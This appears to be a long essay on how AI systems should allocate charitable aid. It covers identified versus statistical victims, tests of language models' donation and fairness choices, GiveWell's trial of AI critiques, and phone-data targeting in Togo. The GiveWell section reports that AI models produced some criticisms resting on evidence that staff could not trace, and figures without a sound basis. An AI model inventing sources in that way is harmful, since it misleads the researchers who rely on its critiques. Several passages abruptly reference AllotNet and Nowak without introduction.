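DiGiovanni's conclusion implies that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer handing out nets to burning them. Some philosophers think this is so obviously false that one of the premises must be wrong. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can simply see which act has better total consequences, and that other moral reasons, such as compassion, still count against burning the nets. The second reply makes the conclusion easier to accept, but the case for nets would then no longer rest on doing the most good.

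*A case for ignoring unawareness* describes the pragmatic response of assuming the argument is wrong, because if it is right, it gives no reason to act differently. But how people should then act depends on which premise they reject. Someone who thinks a clear benefit is reason enough, even when the total effect is unknown, should favour programmes with clear near-term benefits. Someone who thinks a best guess about all the effects is good enough should keep looking for strange long-run effects, and might abandon bed nets because of one.

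### What a more capable AI could settle

A more capable AI could reduce some of this uncertainty. By analysing the birth records of many countries, it might estimate how parents respond to falling child mortality more accurately than existing studies do. If this narrowed the range for *p* from 30–60% to 45–55%, the expected advantage of nets would be between 9 and 31, and nets would be the better choice under every function. But even perfect population forecasts wouldn't settle whether adding happy people makes the world better.

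A system can improve its forecasts of next month's prices by checking thousands of them, but it would have to wait centuries to check a forecast about how bed nets affect civilisation. Success at forecasting prices is weak evidence of skill at forecasting the far future. DiGiovanni suggests comparing forecasting methods in fields where new considerations have often overturned earlier conclusions. An AI developer could do this with historical cases, provided the system hadn't already learned how they turned out.

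A more capable AI would also think of outcomes that no human has considered, but it couldn't know how many it had missed. Each discovery might reverse its ranking again. Asking several copies of the same model wouldn't help much, because they would probably overlook the same things.

An AI can produce an estimate however little it knows. If it reports that nets have an advantage of 9, it has assigned a value, usually zero, to outcomes nobody has thought of, and the user can't see that assumption. The system should list direct and long-run effects separately and state which long-run assumptions would reverse the ranking. Its developer can check for hidden guesswork by adding or removing one speculative effect and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

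An allocator with authority to spend needs a stricter rule. If its estimate of *p* falls from 45% to 40%, it will cancel a bed-net campaign because it now expects the children's survival to do slightly more harm than good. Its owner could prevent this by telling it to ignore long-run effects whose direction nobody can judge, and by deciding in advance that each living person counts as a separate beneficiary.

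## The person asking for help and the people who are only statistics

An allocator that counts each living person separately still deals directly with very few of them. A chatbot or a charity's advice line deals with one named person at a time, who is waiting for an answer. Under the rule of most benefit per dollar, most of the money goes to people the system will never deal with. Philosophers call the person asking for help an identified beneficiary, because the helper knows who will gain. Statistical beneficiaries gain through a small fall in risk across a group, and often nobody can say, even afterwards, which of them the money saved.

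Suppose the mother of a four-year-old called Amina writes to a charity's AI assistant. Amina will die without a $5,000 operation, which is certain to save her. The charity could instead spend the $5,000 on a health programme that lowers the risk of death for 1,000 other children from 1.0% to 0.8%. About ten of those children would die without the programme and about eight with it, so it averts two deaths on average, at $2,500 each. The rule favours the programme by two to one.

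The programme might still save fewer than two children. If each child independently has a 0.2% chance of being saved, there is a 14% chance that the programme saves nobody, a 27% chance that it saves one child, and a 59% chance that it saves two or more. This uncertainty matters much less to a funder that faces the choice many times. With $1 million, it could pay for 200 operations or avert about 400 deaths, probably between 360 and 440.

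### Does Amina have the stronger claim?

Many wrongs are done to a particular person. Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, gives the example of ignoring an SOS, which wrongs the person who sent it. If the charity turns Amina down, her mother knows whom it failed. But if the charity pays for the operation and ten of the other children die, no parent can show that the programme would have saved their child, and there may not even be a fact about which two it would have saved. A family that loses a child has lost just as much whether or not anyone could have predicted which family it would be, even if this uncertainty could suggest that statistical people have weaker claims.

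In a later essay, *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), Hare argues that a helper should do what is best in expectation for everyone. He reasons that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that many dealings with individuals can add up to a dealing with a group. The charity has a good reason to lower the risk to each of the 1,000 children, and grouping them together doesn't cancel those reasons. But this doesn't settle the conflict with Amina, because turning her down isn't best for her.

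Someone who thinks the claims are equal can argue from the time before anyone fell ill. Suppose each of the 1,001 children was equally likely to be the one who would need the operation. A policy of paying for it would have raised each child's chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points, while funding the programme would have raised it by about 0.2. Every parent, including Amina's mother, would have chosen the programme. She can reply that nobody asked her then, and that she now knows what the choice means for her daughter.

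The philosopher Johann Frick would pay for the operation. Frick is a contractualist, which means he thinks an act is right if the helper can justify it to each person affected. A contractualist compares one person's claim with another's and never adds claims together. According to Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), Frick measures each claim by what that person could expect before the outcome is known. The operation would take Amina from certain death to survival. Each of the other children would gain a 0.2-percentage-point fall in risk, so each has a claim only 1/500 as strong. Frick's own case is a trapped miner, Jones, whose rescue would use up money that could instead fund safety work, cutting 100 future miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones, although the safety work would save two miners on average.

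Frick's approach gives a plausible answer in a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. The second vaccine offers each child better prospects, so the helper can justify it to every child's parents, including those of the roughly 1,000 children who will die. A third vaccine would also fail to save 1,000 children, but doctors know in advance which ones. Frick rejects it because nobody could tell those children that it was in their interest.

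But adding more people to the programme never strengthens anybody's claim. If it covered 10,000 children and averted 20 deaths, each child's claim would still be 1/500 as strong as Amina's. Frick concedes that his theory goes too far when the safety work would save 20 miners, and says that concern for people's overall wellbeing should then also influence the decision. He doesn't say how many lives must be at stake before this happens, which an allocator would need to know.

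Rüger objects that the verdict of Frick's theory also depends on what the helper happens to know. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which will slightly disfigure the hostages inside. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist spares Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. On a scale where death is 0, disfigurement 9.5 and full health 10, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Under Frick's theory, you should therefore let the person in the ordinary box die.

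Suppose a blood test would show which two children the programme would save. Each would then have a claim as strong as Amina's, and many contractualists let numbers break a tie, so on their view the charity should fund the programme. Without the test, it should pay for her operation, even though the same children are in danger either way. An AI system with good health records might be able to run such a test, or could choose not to, and it seems wrong for the decision to depend on whether it does.

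Other contractualists compare how people end up. On their view, any child who dies has lost a life, so two deaths outweigh one. Rüger prefers this approach but thinks it should take account of how likely the deaths are. In the mining case, the chance that the safety work would save at least two people is only about 60%, so a contractualist of this kind might still rescue Jones. The odds are almost the same in Amina's case, so the answer there is open too.

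Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, offers a narrower defence of favouring identified people. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. The expected number of deaths is the same. Zameska would destroy the box, because if it is empty, sparing it would endanger a real person for nobody's benefit. On this view, it matters whether a person certainly exists, and a name or a face is only a sign that they do. The argument covers cases where the expected losses are equal, so it can't show that Amina outweighs two expected deaths. It also gives no reason to favour her over the 1,000 children, because they certainly exist too. It might carry more weight against a programme for children who haven't been born yet.

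Another possible reason to help Amina comes from a recent proposal by Stefánsson, cited by Zameska, that extra survival chance matters less the more of it a person already has. If the value of a chance is its square root, raising Amina's chance from 0 to 1 counts as 1. Raising another child's chance from 0.990 to 0.992 counts as about 0.001, so 1,000 such gains also count as about 1. The two options are almost exactly tied, and if extra chance lost value faster than this, helping Amina would come out ahead. Giving priority to the worst off helps her case less than it may seem to, because a child who dies without warning ends up as badly off as she would.

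Philosophers and health researchers debate these questions in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (2015), a collection edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard describes its subject as a tendency to help people known to be in great danger before unidentified people who suffer similar harm, which leads societies to put treatment before prevention. One contributor, Verweij, argues in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue* that contractualism can't justify the rule of rescue, the conviction that an identifiable person in danger must be saved. He finds solidarity more promising, but of limited relevance to health budgets. Solidarity might give Amina's neighbours a reason to pay for her operation, but it gives less of a reason to a foreign charity that is no more connected to her village than to the other children's.

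Francis takes a middle position, in which many serious harms can together outweigh one that is slightly worse, but trivial harms can't. He argues that a helper should sometimes remove a small risk of serious harm from many people instead of saving a few from certain harm. He also argues that Frick's approach gives identified people implausibly high priority.

The positions that favour Amina are most plausible when the numbers of lives at stake are close. Few people would let 20 other children die to save her. An allocator's owner can express this as a weight, as it can when comparing the value of a life with income. If saving an identified child counts as much as averting *w* statistical deaths, and the programme averts a death for $2,500, the charity should pay up to *w* × $2,500 for a rescue. Amina's operation qualifies if *w* is at least 2. With a weight of 3, the charity would refuse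 any operation that costs more than $7,500.

### Do people favour a named victim?

Psychologists have studied this preference for decades, and the evidence for it has become weaker. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found that people cared more about a victim who had already been chosen, even when they learned nothing else about that person. In *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people who were told about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, gave more than people who were given statistics about millions facing food shortages. Teaching people about this tendency made them give less to Rokia and no more to the millions.

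Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results and found a correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to a gap of about 0.10 standard deviations between two averages. The effect was reliable mainly for single victims, such as a photographed child living in poverty. Maier and colleagues then repeated the Rokia study with a plan registered in advance and found no effect on hypothetical donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* page, part of an online record of replications, lists the attempt as failed. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the kind of description would explain 0.3% of the variation in giving.

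This weakens the argument that an AI system must favour named victims because everybody does, but it doesn't decide what the charity should do. Even if most people would save Amina, they could be mistaken. And even if people treat her like anyone else in an experiment with $5, her mother may still have a special claim.

### Sixteen language models and an imaginary $5

Language models learn from text that includes a great many charity appeals, so they might favour named victims even if people don't. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, tested 16 models from nine companies in ten experiments, with 51,955 usable answers in all. In the basic experiment, which supplied 3,726 of them, each model had an imaginary $5 and said how much it would give after reading about either a named child or a large group described in numbers. The models gave the child $4.06 on average and the group $3.79,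 for a *d* of 0.22. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Gift to named child | Gift to statistical group | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
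| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

The dollar amounts are easier to interpret than *d*. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time has a tiny standard deviation, so a trivial gap can produce a large *d*. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the group only five cents more than the child, yet its *d* is −0.30. For the same reason, an effect about twice the human one doesn't mean that the models shift twice as much money.

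Raiyan suggests that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests and give answers people like, strengthens the preference for named victims. The base and tuned versions of LLaMA 3 70B fit this, but they are the only informative pair. In the smaller LLaMA pair, the base model often failed to answer in the required format, and the tuned one gave $5 to everyone. Models built for reasoning did not consistently favour the group. DeepSeek R1 did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the child (*d* = 1.00). All these models have successors, which may behave differently.

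The wording of the prompt mattered a good deal:

| Instruction to the model | Gift to named child | Gift to statistical group | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning instruction | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Reason step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Reason about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Reason about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning widened the gap. Raiyan suggests this may be because a model that starts with a sad story goes on to write reasons that match it, but hasn't checked this explanation against the models' written reasoning. Utilitarian instructions removed the gap and raised gifts to both the child and the group. Explaining the effect to the models didn't help, because it left gifts to the child unchanged and cut gifts to the group by 18 cents.

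A name alone had little effect on the gift. In another experiment, adding a child's age to a bare description raised the gift by 38 cents, but adding sex, name and home town lowered it again, and only a full life story brought it back up. With full stories, one child and a group of eight got the same amount, about $3.59. When models could split the $5 between Rokia and a general fund for millions, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept $1.31. Those averages add up to $5.06, probably because some answers exceeded the limit. Raiyan attributes the extra six cents to rounding, but rounding to the nearest cent can't add that much.

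### What a hypothetical budget leaves out

The donations in this study were imaginary, so the models gave up nothing by making them. Raiyan accepts that the answers might reflect habits of language about generosity rather than a stable preference. A model that writes "$5" in reply to a sad story might behave quite differently when it controls a real account, has to fill in a grant form, and will see the balance fall.

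In nine of the ten experiments, the instructions told the model to answer as a study participant would, "naturally and honestly as a person would". A model trained on text about the Rokia experiment could therefore favour Rokia because it is imitating people accurately. Most of the results on prompting mix the model's own choices with its predictions of what a person would choose.

The experiment also didn't test Amina's choice. It didn't specify how many lives the money would save in each case, so neither answer was clearly wrong, and $5 alone would hardly save anyone. A closer test would give the same model $5,000 to spend on either one certain rescue or two expected ones, then change the numbers until its choice switched, which would reveal its *w*. It would also help to have Amina's mother make the request in a long conversation, because Rokia was only a character in a charity appeal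 and wasn't asking the model for anything.

### What an assistant owes its user

Asking for help is different from being identified, and it may matter more. A doctor knows many people by name who aren't her patients, but she owes her patients much more, because she has agreed to treat them and they have stopped looking elsewhere and told her things in confidence. If doctors quietly gave patients worse advice whenever that would free up resources for sicker strangers, patients would hide symptoms and stop trusting the advice. So even someone who cares only about total benefit has a reason to want doctors to side with their patients.

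A good doctor examines the patient carefully, explains the options, and argues for a treatment the hospital might refuse, but the doctor's duty doesn't extend to the hospital's budget. Somebody else decides how many operations the hospital can afford, and patients generally know this. The doctor would wrong a patient by lying about that decision, or by presenting a refusal made for budget reasons as medical advice.

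An assistant's position is similar in some ways. Amina's mother may have spent her only hour online explaining her daughter's illness to it, and she will reasonably assume that it is trying to help. But the assistant has no licence to lose, and it may be talking to 100,000 other people at once. She is also a statistic to the company that designs it, since any rule for answering her is a rule for answering everyone like her. So it is more natural to say that the charity and the developer owe her something, and that they have to build the assistant to provide it.

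Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives one developer's account of this relationship. Claude acts on behalf of Anthropic, the businesses that build products with it, and its users. Being helpful means considering users' underlying goals and long-term wellbeing as well as their literal requests. Claude should also consider the interests of people it isn't working for, without acting as their representative. A business can restrict what Claude does but can't turn it against its users. Whatever the restrictions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and direct them to emergency services when a life is at risk. Safety and ethics generally take priority when they conflict with helpfulness.

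Under rules like these, the mother can expect honesty and real effort from the assistant. It could check whether a public hospital performs the operation, find other charities that pay for it, and help her write the applications. She can't expect it to hand over the charity's $5,000, because the charity is entitled to decide how to spend its money. That changes if the charity has already promised to pay, and the assistant should then tell staff about the promise.

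But if a donor sees Amina's story on a fundraising page and asks a chatbot whether to give, the chatbot's duty is to the donor, as its user. It should give the donor an accurate comparison: $5,000 would save Amina or avert about two deaths elsewhere. It shouldn't hide the second option to protect Amina, or make the donor feel guilty for choosing her.

### Three designs compared

Suppose the charity has $1 million a year for aid, and 100 families ask for a $5,000 operation like Amina's. The charity also pays for 10,000 long conversations a year, which cost $2 each in computing and staff time.

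An assistant that is partial in conversation and impartial when spending would give every family its full attention but send the $1 million to the health programme, averting about 400 deaths. It would pay for none of the 100 operations unless it found the money elsewhere. This is hard on the families, and the assistant has to tell them early that payment is unlikely, so that they don't spend weeks waiting for it.

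A completely impartial assistant would treat its attention as part of the budget. The conversations cost $20,000, which would avert eight deaths if the charity spent it on the programme. So they are worth keeping only if they do at least as much good, for example by getting one person in 1,250 life-saving care they would otherwise have missed. That is a fair test of whether to run the advice line, but a much worse rule for what to say to Amina's mother. She could never be sure whether the assistant had told her about every hospital or had stopped searching because its time was worth more elsewhere. If users suspect that it cuts searches short, they will stop telling it what they need.

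A charity could also reserve a fixed share of its budget for those who ask. If it sets aside 10%, it can pay for 20 operations and spend the other $900,000 on the programme, which averts about 360 deaths. The expected total is 380 deaths averted, 20 fewer than if the whole budget went to the programme. That difference stays the same even if 1,000 families ask, whereas an assistant that paid for each operation requested until the money ran out would save only 200 children. The share also gives people a way to bring up needs that the charity's estimates have missed.

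If aid goes to those who ask, people with a phone, a common language and some confidence with officials will apply first, and they probably aren't the worst off. Some requests may also be false, since anyone can now use AI to write a moving appeal. If a quarter of the funded requests are false, 20 payments save only 15 children. Choosing the most moving stories would make both problems worse. A lottery among requests that staff have verified would be fairer, though it would give Amina only a one in five chance of getting help.

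For most charities, the best choice is an assistant that favors the user in conversation but spends impartially. It gives users what they can reasonably expect from someone who is helping them, and takes little away from other people. A charity that believes it has a special duty to those who ask can add a reserved share, provided it publishes the size of the share and how many additional deaths it expects as a result. The impartial design suits a system that never talks to the people it ranks.

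Separating conversation from spending takes some engineering, because the same model may be influenced by a story in one task and then have to ignore it in the next. The system that talks to Amina's mother shouldn't be able to approve payments. It can fill in a standard form with the diagnosis, cost, deadline and chance of success, leaving out names and the way the mother told the story. A separate system can then compare a week's forms side by side. This should help, since direct comparison in Raiyan's study narrowed the named child's advantage, though it didn't remove it. The mother should be able to read the form before it is sent, because she is the person most likely to notice a missing detail that matters, such as a surgeon who is only in the country until Friday.

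## Testing how AI systems allocate aid

Using separate systems to talk to Amina's mother and to spend the money does little good if the spending system chooses badly. Before trusting a system with aid, its owner should know which options it tends to choose, whether rewording the question changes its choice, how often its facts and rankings are wrong, and who can overrule it. Researchers have begun to test all four, though usually one at a time and often on models that have since been replaced.

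### Where chatbots would give money

On 9 May 2026, a contributor to an online forum for effective altruists put two questions to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, running some of them at several reasoning settings, for a total of ten configurations. The first question was where the model would give money if it had some to give away. Five of the ten answered in effective altruist terms, with doing the most good as the aim, and two of those five named the movement. Two more borrowed from one of the movement's frameworks or organisations. The other three did neither but still ranked global health first or second. Only three of the ten mentioned animals.

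The second question was which jobs are morally best, and seven configurations answered in effective altruist terms. But the prompt included an instruction to pick an answer, because the models mostly hedged without it.

Wording also affected the answers in other ways. The contributor's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, asked three free chatbots in her own words what they would do with some money, and only one answered in effective altruist terms. A reader wrote to Gemini about taking a son to hospital and wanting to do more for parents with fewer options, and the reply contained nothing resembling effective altruism. Asking in French or Spanish made little difference, but repeating the same question could produce noticeably different answers.

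In January 2026, other forum members scored three chatbots from 1 to 5 on how closely their answers matched evidence-based charity recommendations. The average score was 4.3 for a question about the best charities in the world and 1.3 for one about how to help animals. A question about the best non-profits in Africa averaged 2.2, and the chatbots mostly answered it by listing the largest ones.

Both tests were informal, and the scorers knew what they were looking for. The results may also reflect who writes about the question. Few people ask where to give without mentioning a cause, and effective altruists have probably written a large share of the pages that discuss that question, so a model that repeats the most common answer will give one like theirs. A deployed allocator also has instructions. One reader who uses AI agents to allocate resources to real people's campaigns reported that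 the agents mainly follow the priorities of whoever deployed them. The default answer probably matters most for an ordinary chatbot, which has no instructions about charity.

### Are the models utilitarian?

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, put each of 20 models in charge of a simulated community. Its twelve members were smaller language models of varying ability. In each round the allocator assigned a maths problem or a factual question to one member, which earned a point for a correct answer and incurred a cost for every token, or piece of a word, that it wrote. Shi and colleagues treated the number of tasks a member received as its welfare, as if the tasks were paid work. They scored each allocator by this formula:

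(1 − Gini coefficient) × (correct answers ÷ cost)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone gets the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one member gets nearly all of them, so the first factor measures fairness. The second factor measures efficiency.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
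| Hunyuan-TurboS, the most efficient model | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: choose the member with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose among the members with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly towards utilitarianism, since they accept severe inequality to raise output, but poor judgement explains the results at least as well. Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models on the combined score, and the fairness rule and the efficiency rule each beat all 20. A model that optimised only for output should have come close to the efficiency rule's 122, but the best model reached 69. GPT-5-High was about half as fair as random choice and only about 30% more efficient.

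One cause seems to be relying too much on reputation. Each allocator started with a public rating of every member's general ability, and the models that rank highest as chatbots relied more on those ratings than on results. Limited memory may also have contributed, because the models had access to only the three most recent turns, while the efficiency rule used each member's returns so far.

The word "utilitarian" doesn't fit the experiment either. If welfare is the number of tasks received, moving a task between members doesn't change the total, so a utilitarian who cared about the members would have no reason to concentrate the work. If each extra task were worth less than the last, that utilitarian would share the work equally. An allocator that concentrates tasks on the cheapest reliable member is behaving like an employer, and the same model might divide food among hungry families differently.

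The benchmark gives better evidence about how stable a system's allocations are. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to one sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening penalties for inequality raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness from 0.49 to 0.72 and cut its efficiency from 69 to 51. An owner who shortens a system's answers to save money could therefore unintentionally change who gets help.

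### Rare diseases and equal shares

In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite. They gave 11 models 208 cases about patients with rare diseases, each with two defensible next steps, and told them to reply with only A or B. Each step served one of four principles of medical ethics: helping the patient, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's choices, or justice. When justice was one of the options, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time. The largest share of those choices fell under what Zhao and colleagues call equality, or equal distribution of resources.

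But they define equality in terms of whether a therapy that costs, for example, $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A cost-effectiveness analyst would ask much the same question. At the price of nets in Ituri, $2 million would avert more than 500 child deaths, so a strict maximiser would also refuse the therapy. A case like this therefore can't show whether a model favours equal shares or considers what the money could do elsewhere.

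Zhao and colleagues also found that the models' choices depended much more on who was making the decision than on which model answered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of association with the choices was 0.504 for the decision maker and 0.067 for the model. Models tended to choose justice when a committee was deciding, and the patient's wishes or welfare when an individual or medical team was.

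Some of this pattern comes from the cases. Zhao and colleagues analysed OpenAI's GPT models in more detail, and 324 of the 357 responses to cases with a justice option concerned committees, so the models rarely had the chance to choose justice on an individual's behalf. Presenting the same case once as a committee's decision and once as a doctor's would show how much the framing matters.

### Judging one's own share

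*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asks models to judge divisions as recipients. In one scenario the model is one of four pirates dividing ten items that it values at $236 in total. It gets a trophy and a jacket, worth $73 to it, and must say whether that share is acceptable. The share is proportional because it exceeds a quarter of the total, which is $59. But the model may prefer another pirate's bundle, and if it does, the division isn't envy-free. Han and colleagues gave the models the same questions, in the same order, that 150 people had answered.

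The models were stricter than the people. In one set of divisions that were reasonable but not necessarily envy-free, people who could see every pirate's bundle accepted their share 86% of the time, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19% of the time. When asked whether to swap bundles with another pirate, the models took more than 80% of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took fewer than half. Some people also made swaps that helped the other pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

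The models also applied different standards depending on the question. In their written reasoning, three models usually checked for proportionality or envy when asked whether a share was acceptable, but mostly calculated their own gain when asked about a swap.

Insisting on an envy-free allocation can do harm when the goods can't be divided. If a charity has one ambulance for two villages, whichever village doesn't get it will envy the other. An AI that negotiates for one village and accepts only an envy-free allocation could leave both without an ambulance. Han and colleagues left need and merit out of their scenarios, so their results don't show whether a model would give way to a village with more sick people.

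### Why the results disagree

These tests gave the models different jobs. Like many people, a single model could recommend bed nets to a donor, give most of the work to a contractor with a good reputation, refuse a $2 million drug on a committee's behalf, and reject a share smaller than its neighbour's without any change in its values.

None of the tests gave a model the same choice while changing only its role. Suppose $10,000 could treat 14 children near a road or 10 worse-off children in a remote village. A researcher could ask the same model to advise a donor, rank the two options for a committee, spend the money itself, and argue for the remote village. If the first three answers differ, the role has changed the model's choice. Until someone runs such a test, owners should assume that a model has no single policy for allocating aid and that how they describe the task will largely determine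 what it does.

### GiveWell's trial of AI criticism

A system with sensible preferences still needs accurate estimates. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a trial in which staff asked AI models to criticise GiveWell's work on water chlorination, malnutrition, syphilis, malaria vaccines, seasonal malaria drugs and bed nets. One model first summarised the academic literature. Staff then gave a model that summary and GiveWell's reports, and told it to draft 20 to 30 criticisms, check whether GiveWell had already covered them, and keep the 15 most important.

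About 15% of the criticisms were useful. GiveWell lists 17 that its staff thought worth considering further, six of which were new to them. One of the six concerned malnutrition treatment, which GiveWell assesses partly by comparing children's weight at admission and discharge. Children tend to enter a programme when their weight is at its lowest, and weight fluctuates, so some would have gained weight without treatment.

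Most of the other criticisms either rested on a misunderstanding of GiveWell's work or wouldn't have affected its conclusions, and some relied on evidence that doesn't seem to exist. One model's criticism was that free chlorine might discourage officials from building piped water systems. This was reasonable, but the evidence given for it was focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that staff couldn't trace. The figures attached to the models' criticisms, such as a 15% to 25% fall in cost-effectiveness, also lacked a sound basis.

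Each set of 15 criticisms took about 75 minutes of staff time, mostly for review, or roughly 33 minutes for each useful criticism. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30% were useful, which would halve the time per useful criticism. Phillips, a GiveWell researcher, thought the exercise was worthwhile for less-studied subjects such as syphilis but not for bed nets, and expected a first AI review to be worth doing in almost all cases by the end of 2026. In August 2026, GiveWell was still having more success using AI to catch errors in its spreadsheets.

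*GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* describes an outside developer's attempt to improve on the trial by dividing the work among several AI agents. Some agents propose criticisms, another checks the evidence, another runs the numbers through GiveWell's spreadsheet, and others argue against the results. For water chlorination, 28 of 31 criticisms passed the agents' review, with no invented sources. This rate isn't comparable to GiveWell's 15%, which came from the judgments of its own staff. In a later run on bed nets, where GiveWell's staff had learned little from AI, every criticism passed, which suggests that the agents are too lenient. GiveWell has since built its own system of several agents, which a staff member described as better than the one in the trial.

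Coefficient Giving already uses an AI app that turns a grant idea into a rough cost-effectiveness estimate, which a grant investigator then has to review (Webster 2026, *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work*). Webster warns that AI can still get confused or lack important context. Reviewers should make their own quick estimate before they look at the AI's, because seeing the AI's figure first is likely to bias their own towards it.

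### Phone data in Togo

A basic measure of accuracy for a system that ranks people is the share of eligible people it misses. Togo's Novissi programme sent cash to people's mobile phones during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its rural phase covered the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units, and had enough money for 29% of the people there. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) trained a model on surveys and phone records to predict who was poorest. They compared it with other methods in the rural programme and in a simulated national one.

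| Method | Share of the poorest 29% missed, rural programme | Share missed, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts first | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Ideal household questionnaire | no data | 37% |

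Nowak's range of 55% to 67% for the geographic methods mixes figures from the two columns. In the rural programme, those methods would have missed 61% or 67%.

If a program had money for 290 of 1,000 people, choosing them by phone records would reach about 136 of the poorest 290, the better geographic method 113, and random choice 87. The questionnaire would probably have done better, but Togo had no up-to-date register of households to apply it to, and in practice questionnaires become less accurate as they age. The rural figures are less certain than they look, because Aiken and colleagues had no data on what rural households consumed and defined the poorest by a prediction that captures only about 48% of the variation in consumption.

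The ranking was only one of the barriers to receiving money. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded. If these steps and the ranking were independent, about 14% of the poorest would have received money, and a perfect ranking would have raised the share to less than a third. The steps overlap, so both estimates are rough.

Aiken and colleagues found that the model didn't wrongly exclude women more often than men, but that comparison covers only households with phone records. In rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. The model's precision also fell by 10% to 14% when the model or the phone data was about 18 months old, which removed most of its advantage over geographic targeting.

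### A queue that rejects no one

Under Nowak's rule, AllotNet may rank households but not reject them. This protects people only if the reviewer looks beyond the top of the queue. A reviewer who has money for 290 households and reads only the first 290 files will never see a household that the system wrongly ranked 600th. The charity could mix 30 randomly chosen files from further down the queue into the reviewer's pile without marking them.

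AllotNet has so far been trained only on synthetic data and is far from ready for use. Nowak invented a population with known moral preferences, generated 104 million responses from it, and tested whether the model could recover the preferences. The model recovered them, which shows that the method works on that much data, but the test doesn't show what real people think. The planned study of real people will be several orders of magnitude smaller, and Nowak expects to need a simpler statistical model for comparison.

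Nowak is also keeping the names of the model's seven moral criteria secret until August 2030, so that participants don't learn what the study measures. That makes sense for an experiment, but if a system allocating real aid kept its criteria secret, people waiting for aid couldn't challenge them.

Nowak's tests on household surveys show why people need to check the order in which households receive aid. AllotNet's planner is designed to get the most benefit per dollar. On a survey from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, it left out 64% of the households with the most severe food insecurity, while giving cash to the households with the worst diets would have left out 38%. The planner did better on a survey from Kismayo in Somalia, where it left out 23%, compared with 43% under the diet-based method. Nowak says the planner "is not a poverty targeter" and suggests that programmes for the poor use a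 separate score to decide who is eligible.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI that assesses eligibility for public assistance. That duty wouldn't normally cover a charity's own caseload or a programme in Togo. Nowak plans to meet the same obligations anyway, but cites research showing that human oversight often fails in practice. Reviewers won't correct many mistakes if they have two minutes per file and no authority to move money.

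### One model advising many donors

Even a careful reviewer of a single answer can't see what the model has told other donors. Suppose 100,000 donors each ask a chatbot where to give $200. Charity A can use $5 million at 10 times the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's benchmark, but any further money at only 4 times. Charity B can use at least $15 million at 8 times. If the chatbot recommends A to everyone, the $20 million does as much good as $110 million spent at the benchmark. If it sends $5 million to A and the rest to B, the same $20 million does as much good as $170 million. Recommending A was therefore right for only the first 25,000 donors, whose gifts add up to the $5 million that A can use best.

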